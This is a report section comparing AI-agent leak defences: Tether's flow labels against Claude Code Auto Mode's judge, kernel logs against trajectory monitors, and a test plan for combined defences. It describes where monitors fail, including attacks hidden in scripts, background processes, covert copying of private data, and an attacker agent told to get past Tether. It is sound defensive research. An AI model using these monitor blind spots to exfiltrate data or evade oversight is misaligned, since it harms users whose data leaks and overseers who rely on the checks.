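The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks and tested Auto Mode twice, once with its normal rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

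| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | LinuxArena: attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Giving the judge the policy reduced false alarms on both benchmarks, but the judge did not apply the policy reliably and sometimes allowed connections to addresses outside the permitted list. Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command that starts a script does not show what the script does.

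Tether's perfect score covers only the 344 attacks in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could interpret it. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required someone to read the content, for example because the agent had put malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, used background processes or databases. Tether can block these or refer them to a person, but it cannot yet track data through them. The comparison therefore shows that labels outperform this judge on flows that labels can represent, but a large share of attacks still requires a judge.

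The false-positive rates may also be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined the policy on the benchmark's own runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from search commands that opened every file in a folder, including secret files, which Tether has to treat as read by the agent. Sistla and colleagues tested single agents and left agents that create subagents to future work.

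### Kernel evidence against trajectory monitors

Trajectory monitors read an agent's messages and tool calls, so they miss anything a tool does without reporting it. A kernel log can fill some of these gaps. In a controlled test, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used one to reconstruct a chain in which one process passed data to another through a file. The application's own log did not show this chain. The same method could trace the draft when Ana's agents pass it through a file without logging it.

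King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured the value of such logs on a larger scale. They collected the application's record and the kernel log from 4,047 sessions, then tested ten detectors, from simple classifiers to language models, on each source alone and on both together. The table gives the average AUROC for four kinds of attack that also appeared in the training data.

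| Attack | Messages, prompts and tool descriptions | Kernel log | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies private data into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| A tool or agent reads stored credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Data goes to a different network address | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Planted text in a retrieved document changes the answer | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

The first attack leaves almost no trace in the agent's messages, and the last leaves little in the kernel log. The combination was best on eleven of the study's twelve kinds of attack. On attack families the detectors had not seen in training, it was best for seven of the ten detectors. The highest score on those unseen families, 0.922, came from a small language model trained only on kernel logs.

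King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if a particular sign of the attack had appeared, and for 70 of their 141 attack designs they looked for that sign only in the kernel log. This may have made the attacks easier to find there, which would exaggerate the kernel's advantage. They varied the evidence only for their own detectors and did not run published trajectory monitors. The study covers one agent in one session, analyzed after the session has ended, and explicitly excludes coordination between agents. If Ana's four agents ran in separate containers, somebody would have to join their logs before a detector could find her leak.

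### Testing a combined defence

A test should start with paired tasks, as in the evaluation of SafeFlow, that differ as little as possible except that one leaks. Each channel in the inventory needs its own pairs, because a good average can hide a channel with no protection. For Ana's system, they might look like this:

| Channel | Harmful task | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Message between agents | The reply to Delta contains a figure from the sales file | The reply to Delta contains a figure from the price list |
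| Shared memory | A saved note about sales ends up in next month's letter to Delta | A saved note about Ana's style shapes the same letter |
| File | The mail agent attaches a renamed copy of the sales file | The mail agent attaches a renamed copy of the price list |
| Decision | The agents ask Delta for faster delivery only when sales are high | The agents ask for faster delivery every month |
| Refusal | The reply reveals that a forbidden file exists | After the same refusal, the reply mentions only the order |
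| Combined facts | Delta receives both the order estimate and the growth rate | Delta receives only the order estimate, which Ana has approved |

The testers can reuse the fake data from the inventory, but they should check what left the system instead of relying on the agents' reports. They also need enough runs, because a defence that stops all 30 attempted leaks through one channel could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 attempts without a miss.

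Next, the testers should remove each layer one at a time, as Shim and colleagues did. If removing a layer changes nothing, either the layer is unnecessary or the test contains no leak that only this layer would catch. The testers should also have every layer record a verdict, even after another has blocked the action, to see whether the layers miss the same leaks. Two layers that each miss 10% of leaks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same ones.

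The attackers in the test should know how the defence works and have time to adapt. They should try to defeat the labels, the judge and the approval step separately, since different weaknesses need different repairs. Sistla and colleagues used an agent as the attacker and instructed it to get past Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed gaps such as untracked links between files. They limited these attacks to actions that Tether can interpret. A company should also test the excluded actions and use new attacks after each repair, because a defence will usually stop the attacks its designers have just studied.

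Finally, the testers should count approvals, which a layer such as FLOWSH can reduce. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem that worried Willison and calls it approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But if a person approved 97% of the 500 selected runs without reading them, they would stop only 3% of the leaks, or about one every three days.

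A simulated approver, like the one in FLOWSH's tests, cannot measure how often people approve leaks. Testers should therefore mix known leaks into real employees' approval requests and record how many of the leaks they approve. Kim and colleagues list three choices that affect the result: which actions need approval, how the system alerts the user, and whether one approval also covers later actions. All three should be the same in the test as in daily use.

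The company should use one set of runs to choose thresholds and write policies, and a different set to measure the results. It should repeat the test whenever it adds an agent, a tool or a channel, or replaces a model.
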